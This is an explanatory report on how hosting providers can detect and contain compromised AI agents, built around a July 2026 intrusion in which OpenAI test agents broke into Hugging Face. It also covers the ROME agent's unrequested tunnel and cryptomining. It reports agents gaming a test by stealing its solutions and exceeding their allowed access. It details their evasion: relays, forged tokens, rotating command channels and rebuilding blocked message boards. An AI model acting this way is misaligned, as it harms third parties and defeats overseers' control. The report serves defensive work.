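# How hosting providers can contain a compromised AI agent without harming other customers

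## Hosting, shared infrastructure and compromised agents

A hosting provider runs software or stores data for other people on equipment it owns or rents. Its customers range from a bakery with a one-page website to firms that rent thousands of machines. Most are tenants, customers whose workloads (the running units a provider can act on separately, such as virtual machines) share equipment, internet addresses or network links with strangers' workloads. Sharing keeps hosting cheap, but a problem in one workload, or the provider's response to it, can affect people unconnected to that workload.

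Providers now also host AI agents, some of which do damage. A compromised agent acts against third parties or against its owner's wishes, either because someone hijacked it or because it attacks others to complete its task. Containment means stopping further harm before anyone has found or fixed the cause. The provider can do this by slowing the agent down, cutting it off from most of what it can reach, or disabling the customer's whole account.

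### AI agents and where they run

An AI agent is a language model that a program calls in a loop. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, describes the loop as planning, selecting a tool, executing it and updating the stored state, repeated until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. The tools are ordinary software, such as a browser, a command line, a database, or a mail or payment service. The stored state, or memory, holds the conversation so far, intermediate results and working notes. To use many of its tools, the agent also needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder act on an account. Credentials complicate containment because a copied credential works from anywhere, even after the provider has switched off the machine it came from.

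The model often runs outside the hosting provider's servers. *Hostinger Managed OpenClaw im Test* (Rentrop, 2026), a review of Hostinger's agent hosting, found that the rented server reaches the model over the network through another company's API. The host runs the agent's loop, tools and stored files but does not control the model.

An agent can run on a laptop, but it stops when the lid closes. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, starts itself up every 30 minutes by default. Akamai, a cloud and network company, cites that schedule as a reason to move it to a machine that is always on. Several providers have built products on the same argument. In February 2026 DigitalOcean, a cloud company, put OpenClaw on its managed platform for customers with "always-on" assistants. A month later AWS's *Amazon Lightsail now offers OpenClaw, a private self-hosted AI assistant* (2026) announced a preconfigured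 agent server from Amazon's cloud business, available in 15 regions. Cloudways (2026) moved its managed hosting for OpenClaw and a second agent, Hermes, from free preview to standard pricing in August. Hostinger's cheapest plan cost €6.53 a month when Rentrop tested it.

These are mostly sales announcements, so they show that the product exists but not how many people buy it. Security reporting provides some evidence on numbers. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Managed Openclaw on Lightsail amid Critical Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that tens of thousands of OpenClaw installations were exposed to critical flaws.

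### Kinds of hosting

What a provider can do about an agent depends on which layers of the machine the provider runs. *Anti-Abuse Best Common Practices for Hosting and Cloud Service Providers* (2015), published by an industry body called the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), sorts hosts by who controls the hardware, the operating system and the software, and who deals with abuse. As a rough rule, a provider can look inside the layers it runs, but it sees only what crosses the boundary from the layers above, mainly network traffic. The table applies that rule to the kinds of hosting where agents are likely to run.

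| Kind of hosting | Who runs the operating system | What the provider can see | What the provider can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared web hosting | Provider | Files, processes, mail and logs of each site | One site, script or mailbox |
| Virtual server | Usually the customer | Traffic in and out, processor and disk use | The virtual machine, or only its network access |
| Dedicated server | Customer | Traffic in and out | The machine's network link or power |
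| Container or sandbox | Provider, beneath the customer's code | Traffic, resource use, sometimes each tool call | One container or session, sometimes one credential |
| Platform on a larger cloud | Platform or its customer | The platform sees its customers' workloads; the cloud sees the platform's machines | The platform can stop one workload; the cloud can stop a machine or the platform's whole account |

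Shared web hosting puts many customers' sites on one operating system that the provider administers. The provider can open a customer's directory, find the offending script and disable it.

A virtual server is a slice of a physical machine that behaves like a separate computer. M3AAWG's table assigns responsibility for its operating system to the provider, but the large cloud providers now divide the work differently. AWS and DigitalOcean both make the customer responsible for the operating system inside the virtual machine, including its security patches, so the provider monitors the server from outside. On its Nitro servers, AWS has also removed any way for its own staff to log in to the host or read a customer's memory. On other systems, an administrator may well be able to read that memory. The provider can see network traffic in either case. When a customer's virtual server sends out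 a flood of traffic, DigitalOcean disables the server's normal internet access but leaves a recovery console open so that the owner can log in and recover the contents.

With a dedicated server, the customer has the whole physical machine and usually full administrative control. The provider can act against a compromised agent through the space, electricity and connection it supplies.

A container packages a program with the files it needs and shares an operating system with other containers. A sandbox is an isolated environment for running unvetted code, including most of what an agent writes. Cloudflare, a network company, opened its sandboxes to all customers in April 2026. It starts a sandbox on request and stops it when it is idle. A customer on the standard plan can run 15,000 sandboxes of the smallest size at once, so one account can hold many separate agents. In August, DigitalOcean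 began a private preview of a similar service that gives each agent session its own small virtual machine. A paused session can resume in as little as 200 milliseconds with its files and running processes intact.

These agent platforms give the provider finer control than a virtual server does. Cloudflare can add credentials to an agent's requests at a proxy, a relay for outgoing traffic, so the agent never holds them. DigitalOcean's gateway keeps its customers' credentials away from both the model and the machine where the agent runs, and applies permissions and approvals centrally. The operator of such a relay could withdraw one credential and leave the rest of the agent running, though this does not help with a key that the customer has pasted into a file. The provider also maintains the base software. In October 2026, DigitalOcean rebuilt its agent templates to close a flaw that let outsiders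 run code, and every new session on those templates got the fix automatically (DigitalOcean, 2026). Owners of self-managed virtual servers would have had to install it themselves.

Some products do not fit a single row of the table. Cloudways, for example, patches and backs up its customers' agent servers, much as a shared web host would, but gives each customer full remote access to the machine.

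Some hosting providers rent their machines from a larger provider. M3AAWG warns that resellers can sell to further resellers, and that each added step can delay the handling of abuse. The upstream cloud sees the smaller provider as one customer with many machines, so suspending that customer's account affects everyone who hosts with it. Railway is one such platform, and TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) put its users at over three million. Khanduri and De Arkland's *Incident Report* (2026) recounts that all Railway users' workloads became unreachable in May 2026 after Google Cloud suspended the platform's account by mistake.

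### What tenants share, and what isolation covers

Isolation means that one tenant's workload cannot read or alter another's, or take the resources it needs. The degree of isolation depends on the type of hosting. Shared web hosting relies on file permissions and user accounts within one operating system. Containers are more strongly isolated but still share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw there can expose every container on the machine. Virtual machines each have their own kernel and share only the hardware and the thin layer of software that divides it up. A dedicated server serves only one tenant.

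Good isolation protects other customers from a compromised agent, but it protects them much less from the provider's efforts to contain the agent, because customers share several things outside the machine.

Under the older system of internet addresses, IPv4, addresses are scarce, so one address may serve many customers' sites, and blocking it blocks them all. The newer system, IPv6, has so many addresses that M3AAWG saw no reason for customers to share them. It advised giving each customer a separate block of 2⁶⁴ addresses, partly so that the target of an attack could block the offender without blocking everyone else on the same host. Domains can raise the same problem. Cloudflare's sandboxes let an agent publish a live preview at a public web address, and if a provider puts many customers' previews under one of its own domains, blocking that domain blocks them all.

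Mail systems judge addresses by reputation and check lists of those with a record of abuse. M3AAWG notes that people usually associate a shared mail address with the company that owns it rather than with any one sender. One tenant's spam can therefore prevent other tenants' mail from being delivered. Tenants also depend on the provider's control systems, which handle logins, start machines and direct traffic to them. If those systems fail, a workload may keep running but be unreachable.

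Agents can also share a single account with other applications. Cloudways advertises that an agent shares a dashboard and a bill with the customer's other applications, and it invites agencies to host a separate agent for each client. A provider that disables such an account because of one agent also takes down the customer's other applications, such as a web shop, and possibly the agents of several unrelated businesses.

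### Three cases of a compromised agent

How a provider should treat the customer depends on how the agent came to do harm.

An attacker may have hijacked an honest customer's agent by planting instructions in something the agent reads. Dehghantanha gives the example of a coding assistant with web access and a command line, whose user asks it to fetch a popular software project. Someone has added an instruction to the project's description for any AI to download and run a certain program. The assistant treats this as part of its own instructions and runs the program, although the attacker never touched the customer's account. An attacker can also steal credentials and act in the customer's name. If a stolen token permits more than the agent's task required, the attacker can move on to other services and run up the customer's bill. In both cases the customer is a victim who has data to recover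 and usually has good reason to cooperate.

An agent may also attack others while pursuing the task its owner gave it. In July 2026, by OpenAI's own account, agents trying to solve assigned test problems broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In such a case there may be no intruder to remove, and restoring the agent from a clean backup achieves little if it then receives the same task with the same tools. The owner may not know about the attack but can end it by withdrawing the task, so a quick way to reach the owner is especially valuable.

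The attacker may instead have opened the account themselves. The agent is then only loosely "compromised", since it is doing what its owner wants. M3AAWG treats fraudulent accounts as a special case in which many of the usual courtesies don't apply. The provider should take care not to alert the account holder to its actions, and should not let them retrieve the data, which an ordinary customer may do even after termination. Innocent customers may still share the account's address, so the provider should take care when blocking it.

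These cases can look alike to the provider, which may see only a sudden burst of unsolicited connections to other machines. The available guidance favours presuming that the customer is a victim. DigitalOcean tells customers that an outgoing flood usually means someone has broken into their server, and M3AAWG traces phishing pages primarily to customer accounts that outsiders have taken over. Neither gives figures, and both describe ordinary servers and websites, so the presumption is weaker for agents. A provider may destroy a victim's data if it wrongly treats the customer as a fraudster, but sending a warning to an actual fraudster gives them time to move.

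### Three kinds of collateral damage

Collateral damage is harm that a containment step causes to anyone other than the attacker, including the hijacked agent's owner. Some of it is unavoidable, since stopping a hijacked agent also stops its useful work. The rest happens in three ways.

The provider may pick the wrong target. For example, a host might mistake a university's authorised security scan of its own network for an attack and shut the server down. The main protection is to gather better evidence before acting.

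A provider may also identify the right agent but act too broadly. For example, a host might stop one hijacked agent by blocking an address that also serves forty small shops. More evidence against the agent would not help the shops. To spare them, the host would have to block something smaller than the address, which it can do only if the hosting product allows it.

Finally, the failure may spread to those who depend on the target. For example, a host might pause only a hijacked booking agent and leave three clinics unable to take appointments. The clinics are customers of the agent's owner, not of the host, and the host probably does not know they exist.

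## Where a hosted agent can be cut off, and by whom

An agent needs a machine to run its loop, egress (network traffic leaving that machine), credentials, accounts where it stores files, and a model to choose its next step. An agent that attacks other people's systems usually also needs a command channel, which carries instructions to the machines it has taken over and returns the results. The hosting provider normally controls the machine and its egress. Other companies often control the rest, and each company can cut off only the part it controls.

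| Part | Who can cut it | What the cut stops | What survives | Who else it hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Host or customer | Everything running there | Copied credentials, files and programs elsewhere | The owner and users of other software on the machine |
| Egress | Host or customer | Attacks and stolen data leaving the machine | Local programs and data, traffic to permitted destinations | Users of any software there that needs outside connections |
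| Credential | The company that issued it, often its owner too | Use of that key from anywhere | Other keys, sometimes sessions already open | The owner's own applications |
| Storage account | Storage company or account owner | Passing tools and stolen data through it | Copies already taken | The owner and anyone who downloads from the account |
| Command channel | The company whose service carries it | New instructions by that route | Installed programs, other routes | Other users, if the company blocks a whole service |
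| Model | The company running the model | New decisions on every machine at once | Installed programs, stolen credentials | Other applications on the same key or model |

The table assumes that an agent has only one of each part. The agents in the July 2026 intrusion had spares for most of these parts, so cutting off any one part had much less effect.

### The course of the July 2026 intrusion

Hugging Face stores AI models and datasets and processes them on its own servers. OpenAI's agents broke in while taking ExploitGym, a test of the ability to attack software. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted at length in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), concluded that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating and found that roughly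 700 agents had coordinated, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board beforehand. All of the agents ran in OpenAI's own test environment, so no hosting provider had them as a customer, but outside that environment they worked largely through hosted services.

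Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. That day the agents took over an application that a customer was running on the cloud company Modal, and launched the rest of the attack from it. Accounts differ on the exact time. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives 04:01 as the time of the first command with full administrative rights, while OpenAI says the agents first ran code there at 08:30 and gained those rights at 11:34. At 18:14 the agents found a leaked login for a stranger's account at a storage company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", and 45 minutes later they were uploading to the account.

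On 10 July the agents found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. Early on Saturday 11 July, they got secrets out of one of Hugging Face's workers, the machines that process users' datasets. They ran their first command on a worker at 16:07. By OpenAI's count, they went from one worker to administrator access in several clusters (groups of machines managed together), including control of the underlying machines, in under 13 hours. noze dates the stolen credential that opened several clusters at once to 22:43 that evening, less than seven hours after the first command.

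The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Their last recovered action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets apparently connected with the test.

### The machine and its egress

The Modal application was built to compile and run code that anyone on the internet sent it, and its owner had put it online without a login. Modal said its isolation kept the agents' code inside that customer's container, and that no other customer's workload was affected. OpenAI also reported no compromise of the underlying platform. The owner's identity is not public. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes a 30 July correction in which Hugging Face attributed the application to an unknown third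 party.

Since the isolation held, Modal could in principle have stopped that one container and affected only its owner and the application's users. The agents would have lost what Hugging Face called their control, staging and egress base, but they would have kept running because their loops ran at OpenAI. Hugging Face also found that the agents worked across many short-lived environments and rebuilt their tools in each new one. They had at least one other way out. On 12 July they copied a 731-megabyte file through the Modal container, and a few hours later they fetched the same file through a relay inside OpenAI's network.

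Modal or its customer could also have left the container running and restricted its outgoing connections. According to OpenAI, the agents used the container as a relay to query other companies' services with exposed credentials, forward requests through temporary tunnels, return results through public paste services, and publish to Hugging Face, all of which require outgoing connections. An application that only compiles and runs submitted code may need few or none, so its ordinary users might not have noticed the restriction. Modal recommends that customers limit a public application's outgoing access to what it needs.

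A list of permitted destinations works better than a list of forbidden ones, but only if it excludes public services that relay traffic for anyone. When the agents' direct outgoing traffic was blocked, noze reports, they relayed it through an open proxy that someone had published on Hugging Face. Excluding Hugging Face can be awkward for a customer whose legitimate software downloads models from it every day.

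There is no public record of who shut down the launchpad or when. Modal did not say in its statement when it learned of the takeover, or whether it or its customer closed the application. OpenAI did not mention closing it in the account of its own containment work. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the launchpad during what it called a "counter-intervention" to stop the intrusion. This means Hugging Face, or someone helping it, accessed data on the container, but it does not establish who turned the container off. The best-established end point is the last recovered action on 13 July, and the cutoff that preceded it was on Hugging Face's side.

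### Credentials and storage accounts

Only the issuer or the owner can revoke a copied key, and in July the agents held keys from many issuers. OpenAI lists credentials for Hugging Face's code repositories, private network, messaging platform, databases and public cloud accounts, plus dozens of keys to other companies' services. Hugging Face had to replace those one by one. It also advised all its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, which created work for people the agents had not affected.

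Late on 12 July the agents used one of the stolen keys to enrol the Modal container in Hugging Face's private network, and within two hours they were downloading source code through that connection. Hugging Face could have removed the container from its network without Modal's help and without affecting the application on Modal. Quarantining a credential this way disrupts far fewer people than stopping a machine, but its owner has to know which credential to withdraw.

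Some stolen secrets let the thief make new credentials. The agents took a key that Hugging Face used to sign access tokens and, as noze describes, could then produce valid tokens of their own. Hugging Face could not have revoked those tokens one at a time as fast as the agents could make them. Replacing the signing key solves this, but it normally also invalidates the legitimate tokens signed with it.

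At Organization 1, the agents logged in to someone else's account with a valid password they had found in a public archive of pasted text. From 9 to 13 July, they used the account to store credentials, attack tools and data from Hugging Face. OpenAI found no sign of harm to Organization 1 beyond that account. The storage company could have locked the account, but this would have disrupted its owner and anyone who relied on the owner's public files. Deleting whole repositories would have done more damage than necessary, because one agent had added its material to an existing repository.

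Immediate deletion would also have destroyed evidence. The agents' files were still in the account when OpenAI traced it on 19 and 20 July, about a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. OpenAI arranged to preserve the files before they were removed, and its staff found among them the Hugging Face credentials that connected the two companies' investigations. A storage company in this position does better to block access to the files and keep a copy.

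OpenAI's wider count, published on 28 July, was four accounts on four outside services. According to Lowenstein's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, the agents used one account as a relay and staging point and another for storage, and only read from the other two. Locking the last two would have protected their owners but would not have slowed the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents did not use them for it.

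### The command channel

The agents used a public dataset on Hugging Face to send instructions to the Hugging Face workers they had taken over, rather than connecting to them directly. OpenAI describes a small program on each worker that fetched the dataset's command file every five seconds, ran anything new and uploaded the results to the same dataset. Hugging Face therefore controlled both ends of this channel and could have closed it by disabling that one dataset, which no legitimate user needed. The programs would have kept running and checking for commands, but would have received none.

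The dataset was one of several channels. noze reports that the main one was a public service for capturing web requests, where the agents used more than a hundred single-use addresses. They kept more programs on paste sites and file-drop sites, and hid compressed data in the revision history of public datasets. Blocking any one of those addresses would have achieved little, and blocking a whole paste site would have cut off everyone who uses it for ordinary text, while the agents could have moved to another site. Hugging Face observed them switching channels whenever it blocked one.

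Inside OpenAI, the agents also coordinated through the message board, which only OpenAI could remove. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) records that OpenAI deleted the messages on an earlier version of the board after an outage on 4 July. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next afternoon the agents had built a new board. Removing the channel while the agents kept running therefore delayed them by about a day. On 20 July, OpenAI, which by then was also stopping the test runs, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages.

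### The model

An agent cannot decide what to do next without a model, whichever machine it runs on. The company that serves the model can end one session, revoke a customer's key, close the customer's account or withdraw the model from every customer. Revoking a key also stops any other application that uses it. The hosting provider can cut off access to the model only by blocking its customer's connection to the model company.

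In July, OpenAI was both the model company and the agents' operator, so cutting the agents off disrupted outsiders unusually little. It began stopping the test runs at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, five and a half hours after an internal alert. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all workloads using the main model's family, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the main model, which only a small number of its staff had been using for research. The second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, but OpenAI reported no effect on the availability of its products.

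Even stopping the model can leave keys and code behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model came across key material and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to an internal system, with no further involvement from the first agents. After the model stops, someone has to clean up the machines and replace the keys, or another agent can use what remains to get back in.

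Some agents don't depend on a model company. Google's threat researchers suspect that one group with links to China broke into cloud environments and ran an openly downloadable model there, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). No model company can monitor or switch off such a copy, but the provider hosting the machine can.

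A model company can also refuse requests because of their content, but this is imprecise. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how commercial models' safety filters blocked the company's staff when they submitted the attack logs for analysis, so they had to switch to a model on their own servers. OpenAI, meanwhile, had deliberately turned off the corresponding safeguards for its test.

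### Who learned what, and when

OpenAI had the earliest warning. On 27 June, before the agents reached Hugging Face, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Hugging Face was the first to learn of the attack on its systems and had responded by 13 July. It announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. At that point it knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not which model the system used, or whether that model was a commercial service or openly downloadable. It therefore did not know which model company to ask for a shutdown.

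The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI received the alert that led it to stop the test runs, but it still had no indication of a link to Hugging Face. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the files at Organization 1 and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them in response to the intrusion. While investigating, it had also found the same Organization 1 account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI realized from that exchange that its agents were probably the intruders, and it said so publicly the following day.

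It is less clear when the other services found out. Modal's chief technology officer confirmed the company's part on 28 July, in comments reported by Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*. That was a day after Hugging Face published its timeline and 15 days after the last recovered action, though Modal may have known earlier. At about the same time, OpenAI promised to notify the affected services directly, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI has not named Organization 1 or said when it told that company. It is also not public whether any of the paste sites noticed their part in the attack.

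### How fast agent-run attacks move

On 11 July, the busiest day, the agents took 7,677 recorded actions, an average of more than five a minute. The program on the workers checked for commands every five seconds. If a person had taken ten minutes to approve a cutoff, the program would have checked another 120 times in the meantime.

Other agent-run attacks reported in 2026 were faster still. On 10 May, the security company Sysdig observed one that went from a publicly reachable programming notebook to the theft of a database in under an hour, according to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*. The attack spread its traffic over 11 outgoing addresses, so blocking one would have left the other ten usable. Google reported a criminal group whose agents collected thousands of other people's credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI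 to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a slower case, in which a lone attacker using AI spent 72 hours on an extortion attack against one company's AWS environment. The security firm Sygnia estimated that the same work would have taken weeks without AI.

These figures aren't directly comparable, because some run from break-in to theft and one covers a whole campaign. The companies that published them mostly sell security services and have reason to pick striking cases. Still, in three of the four attacks, counting July's, the decisive stage took less than a day. A provider that reads abuse reports on the next working day would have been too late for all three, and the July agents took over Hugging Face's clusters on a weekend.

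The July agents were slower at the start. After taking over the launchpad, they spent about two days at Modal, Organization 1 and elsewhere before getting the first secret out of a Hugging Face worker. An early cutoff would have had far more time to take effect than one made after 11 July.

### The cut that would have stopped most

Stopping the test runs at OpenAI would have been the most effective way to contain the agents, with the least harm to others. On 9 July, it would have halted all the agents at once, before they had any of Hugging Face's production secrets, and interrupted only a test. Cutoffs by outside services would have been much less effective, because the agents could replace a container, a storage account or a paste site.

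A hosting provider's best option was probably to restrict outbound traffic from the one container at Modal. This would have removed the agents' main outside base without affecting other customers. It is uncertain how long this would have delayed the agents, because they already had a relay inside OpenAI's network. Once they were inside Hugging Face, that company's own measures mattered more, because it could cut off access through its network, dataset and credentials at the same time.

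None of the companies had the information to choose between these options at the time. Modal was hosting an application that ran strangers' code, as it was built to do. Organization 1 had a customer logging in with the right password and uploading files. Each paste site carried only a small part of the traffic. Hugging Face could see the attack but not its source. OpenAI had records of the agents' activity and the power to stop them, but for a week after the attack ended it did not connect that activity with the intrusion at Hugging Face. The two companies made the connection by comparing a few credentials, an account name and a server name.

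## Detecting a compromised agent from the provider's side

To restrict the July agents' container in time, Modal would first have had to notice that something was wrong. A hosting provider can learn a lot about a workload without opening the customer's files or messages. From its network equipment, it can see which addresses the workload contacts, when, how much data passes, and on which port (a numbered entry point that a machine keeps for one service, such as web or mail). It can also see the physical machine's processor load, the customer's payment history, and a log of requests to its management interface, through which customers start machines and create credentials.

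### What each signal catches

None of these signals is peculiar to AI agents, and honest customers set off every one of them.

| Signal | What it can catch | Honest workloads that set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Number of connections | Password guessing, floods of traffic, mass break-in attempts | Crawlers, mail services, monitoring tools |
| Destinations | Known command channels, relays, servers that coordinate cryptomining | Ordinary busy agents, developers' tools that fetch code from many places |
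| Port sweep (trying many ports or machines to see which answer) | A search for machines to break into | Authorised security tests, network inventories |
| Processor load | Cryptomining, password cracking | Batch jobs, video encoding, scientific computing |
| Account age and payment history | Accounts opened with stolen cards | New customers, people paying from abroad |
| Management calls | A thief exploring an account or creating keys and machines | Deployment scripts, inventory tools |
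| Keys in public code | Credentials that a stranger may already be using | Test keys, expired keys |

Ports and failed connections can help a provider tell scanning from crawling. A scan produces many refused or unanswered connections, often on ports for databases or remote logins. A crawler may contact more machines in an hour than an attacking agent does all day, but it usually keeps to the web ports, and most of the machines answer. These patterns don't show whether the target's owner agreed to a scan. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes attackers using AI frameworks built for penetration testing, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find their weaknesses. Authorized and hostile scans can therefore come from the same software. A provider could avoid some false alarms by letting customers register their tests beforehand.

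Behaviour that looks suspicious to a provider is sometimes what the customer's application is meant to do. *‘Agents find a way’ as AI attacks evolve* (Moyo, 2026) reports Modal's explanation that its customer had built the application to run strangers' code. Modal would probably have learned more from the application's network destinations, which included temporary tunnels and paste sites, than from the code execution itself.

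Processor load is most useful for detecting cryptomining, the use of someone else's computing power to earn cryptocurrency. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attackers who broke into exposed AI systems, collected credentials and mined. A miner keeps processors busy for days, but so does a simulation, and in 2019 DigitalOcean's automated checks for mining locked out a small company that was running a batch job. Load reveals less about the agent itself, because its model usually runs elsewhere and its loop needs little computing. An agent that is copying a database may barely increase the load.

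Management calls can reveal a thief who is finding out what a stolen credential opens. A rule from the monitoring company Elastic, *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource*, looks for a burst of these inventory requests from one identity. Elastic rates the alarm as low severity and lists compliance scripts, deployment tools and security scanners as possible legitimate causes. In the AI-run intrusion described in Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS*, 56 calls went out in 141 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person typing but possible for a script. The rule runs every five minutes. The record of that intrusion covers 16 days, so even a check this slow could have been useful. It would have left little time in the attack described in Underhill (2026), *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes*, where the attackers got from stolen credentials to administrator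 rights in less than ten minutes.

A provider can also search public code for strings in the format of its own keys. It issued the keys, so it knows which account each one belongs to and can warn the owner or revoke the key. A match shows only that a key is exposed, not that anyone has used it. But waiting for proof of misuse is expensive. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts victims' losses from hijacked model and cloud accounts at hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent bills. The July agents depended heavily on exposed keys. As early as 26 May, in an unrelated run, OpenAI's agents found six public Hugging Face tokens and used one to set up a web relay there. The 14 credentials they found on 10 July were in a dataset on Hugging Face's own site, where the company could in principle have found them first.

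Account age and payment history are mainly useful for detecting fraudulent accounts. They are misleading when someone hijacks an established customer's account, because the hijacker inherits that customer's good record.

### Why most alarms are wrong

Suppose a provider runs 1,000,000 workloads, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector catches 99% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

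- True alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alarms that are right: 99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

The detector wrongly flags only one honest workload in a thousand, but there are nearly 10,000 honest workloads for every hostile one. A provider that shut down every flagged workload would therefore cut off about ten honest ones for each hostile one. If staff first spent ten minutes checking each alarm, the 1,099 alarms would take 183 hours, or more than four weeks of work for one person.

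These figures are illustrative and cover a single round of checks. If daily checks produced new false alarms at the same rate, the provider would face about 1,000 a day.

Adding a second signal can greatly increase the share of alarms that are correct, even if that signal is much cruder than the first. Suppose the second signal catches 90% of hostile workloads and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, and the provider acts only when both signals go off. This leaves 89 of the 99 true alarms and 50 of the 1,000 false ones, so 64% of the remaining alarms are correct. However, the provider misses ten more hostile workloads.

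| Rule for raising an alarm | Hostile workloads found | Honest workloads flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Both signals, the second cruder | 89 | 50 | 64% |
| Both signals, equally good | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Both signals, the second cruder and overlapping | 89 | 500 | 15% |
| Either of two equally good signals | 100 | 2,000 | 5% |

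Every row except the fourth assumes that the signals are independent, so an honest workload that sets off the first is no more likely than any other honest workload to set off the second. The fourth row assumes that half of the honest workloads that set off the first signal also set off the second. An authorised security test might do this, because it produces both a port sweep and an unusual number of connections, and it would be a mistake to count those as two pieces of evidence. A port sweep from a workload whose owner's key appeared in public code the day before is better evidence, because the two facts have different causes.

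AWS gives a similar example for its customers' security teams. Failed identity requests in one region, sign-ins without a second authentication factor, and unusual calls to a model service from another region are all part of one intrusion, though each could have an innocent cause. As the last row of the table shows, a provider that added more detectors and acted on any single alert would catch nearly every hostile workload but would also double the number of honest customers affected.

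### The ROME agent and the cloud firewall

Alibaba researchers faced this uncertainty as customers of their own company's cloud while training an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), their paper on the project, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers early one morning. The violations included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptomining. The team first suspected a faulty outbound-traffic setting or a break-in from outside.

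The violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code. In one case, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing encrypted connection that lets an outside computer send commands back in. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop this. The agent had also diverted graphics processors to cryptocurrency mining. The task prompts hadn't asked for the tunnel or the mining.

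The firewall detected the harm but could not have identified its cause, which appeared only in the customer's training logs. Without the customer's help, a provider might have searched for a nonexistent intruder, or restored the servers from a clean copy only for the traffic to resume with the next training run. The researchers' account is the main evidence for the episode, and it gives neither dates nor the number of incidents. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that the team and Alibaba did not immediately respond to requests for comment. It also reported that the researchers tightened the agent's restrictions and changed its training.

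### The alarms at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had access to the agents' logs as well as the network signals, and still did not stop the agents in time. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a port sweep inside the research network set off an alarm. Responders found that the agents were using an internal store of software packages as a message board and as a route into the network. OpenAI let the run continue on the advice of the on-call staff.

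The agents had obtained administrator credentials for the package store the day before. Responders discovered that compromise only on 5 July, after the agents' heavy traffic had brought the store down and set off another alarm. This time they found an unauthorised user account and plugins that could run commands. OpenAI took the store offline and blocked the weaknesses it knew about before resuming its tests. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the messages between agents were.

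On 19 July, an alarm for unusual identity-related calls finally led OpenAI to stop the test. A cloud provider can get the same kind of signal from its management interface.

OpenAI's report does not give the reasoning behind the June advice. In a test of attacking software, a port sweep may have looked like part of the exercise. Hosting providers face a similar problem when a customer explains that a sweep is an authorised security test. The explanation may well be true, but the provider should also check whether the sweep stayed within the systems the test covered. In June, the detector worked and the responders found the right run, but they misjudged how serious it was.

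### Detection and forensics at Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that triages security records, separating likely attacks from daily noise. According to Hugging Face, correlating several signals exposed the compromise. That fits the arithmetic above, except that a model rereading the same records adds judgment but no independent evidence. An attacker could also plant instructions for the triage model in text that ends up in those records, such as file names.

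Hugging Face's disclosure gives neither the time of the first alarm nor the false alarm rate, so it is hard to judge how well the triage works in general. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the response on the weekend of the attack was too slow.

An alarm may cover only a small part of an attack, so someone still has to find out how far the attack went. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of AI agents as incident investigators, includes a simulated server on which the attacker has planted a login key, a disguised cryptominer and several ways of restarting the miner. The two alarms given to the investigator cover only the attacker's remote command session and its outgoing connection. Closing that connection would leave the miner and the key in place.

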